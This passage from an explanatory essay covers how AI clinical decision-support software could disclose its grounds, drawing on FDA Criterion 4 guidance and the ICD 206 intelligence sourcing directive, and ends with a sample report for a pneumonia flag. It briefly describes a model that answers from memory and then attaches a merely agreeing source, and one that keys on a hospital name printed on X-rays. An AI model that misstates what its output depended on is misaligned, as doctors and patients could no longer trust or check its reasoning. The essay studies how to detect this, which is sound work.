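For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers identify the required inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and say which patients their data came from. It also recommends that the output for each patient give relevant details and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The clinic's doctor would have learned from such a notice that no laboratory value had reached the software, which highlighting on the X-ray would not have shown her.

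Two of the FDA's examples are programs that fail because they disclose too little. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its data, or the key variables that influenced the recommendation. The other ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies, but doctors can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient. The first program would need to provide provenance and some account of influence, and the second mainly support.

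Supporting evidence can be enough for a doctor to make her own decision. If she has the guideline and the patient's results, she can work out whether antibiotics are justified, even if the software reached its advice in a different way. But she won't find out if the software's reasoning was bad, and may trust it on a later patient whose case is less clear.

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet Criterion 4, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also warns that people tend to follow automated suggestions too readily, especially under time pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. The experiments with cars and X-rays suggest that even doctors with enough time and all the right material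 may miss errors.

### How intelligence analysts cite

Intelligence analysts have long written for readers who must act on conclusions without seeing all the evidence. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, regulates analysts' citations.

Analysts must add a numbered reference whenever they mention a source directly or a specific judgment depends on it. Material that only provides background goes in a separate, optional list, with a short explanation of why it is there. Analysts may not use this list merely to show how widely they have read. The directive separates sources that affected the analysis from sources that were only available, which a list of retrieved documents under a chatbot's answer usually does not do.

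References should cite the most original suitable source. If the doctor at the clinic wrote "suspected pneumonia" because of the radiologist's report, the reference should cite the report, so that a reader is less likely to count the same evidence twice. Each reference also needs to describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts, or a possible motive to deceive. A companion directive, *ICD 203*, includes describing the quality and credibility of sources in the general standards for analysis.

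ICD 206 strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. To judge whether the two verdicts meaningfully corroborated or contradicted each other, the car buyers would have needed a summary that pointed out that both came from one model and one asking price.

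The directive also addresses practical problems that AI systems face. Agencies must keep records of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages and chats, usually for at least a year. If a crisis leaves no time for full references, they must reissue the product with references within 30 days. Public versions omit the sourcing, so only readers with the right clearance get the most complete report. Federal News Network reported that a further standard, from December 2024, covers public and commercial information, including services that use AI.

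All this relies on analysts to say honestly and accurately what their judgments depended on. An analyst may form a view first and then cite a report that happens to agree, much as a model can answer from memory and then attach a supporting passage. The directive has no test that removes a source and repeats the analysis. Software can run that test, so a report from the clinic's system could use the ICD 206 format and state the measured effect of removing each source instead of relying on an analyst's account.

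### A report on the woman's flag

For the clinic's original system, such a report might read as follows.

> **Pneumonia: 0.88.** The C-reactive protein result (240 mg/l) is on file but did not reach the software. In hospital patients with acute respiratory symptoms, a level above 200 mg/l makes pneumonia likely. When we covered the hospital's name on the film, the image score fell from 0.93 to 0.40 and the flag disappeared. Covering the lungs barely changed the score. Replacing the doctor's note with another patient's made no difference.

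The missing value comes first because the doctor can act on it immediately. The next three sentences concern influence, and each names the change the clinic made, so she can see what it did and didn't test. The last sentence concerns support and would be true whatever the software had done. She could reasonably reject the software's grounds, accept the diagnosis because of the laboratory value, and report the fault.

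The woman would need a different version. It could leave out the image scores and list the data the software received about her, who made the final decision, how much that person relied on the flag, and how to have an error corrected.

The tests in the doctor's version take only a few extra runs for each patient, but choosing them takes knowledge. A person would think to cover the corner of the film only if they suspected that the model was using the hospital's name printed there. An automatic report based only on tests of whole modalities would show that the film had a large effect, and could make the doctor more confident that the model had read the lungs when it hadn't.

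Before using these reports, the clinic should test them on past cases that include many wrong flags. Some doctors would see the report and others only the probability, and the clinic would compare how often each group accepted correct flags and rejected wrong ones. If the doctors who saw the report accepted more correct flags but rejected fewer wrong ones, as with the separate verdicts on used cars, the report would have made the software more convincing without helping them find its mistakes.
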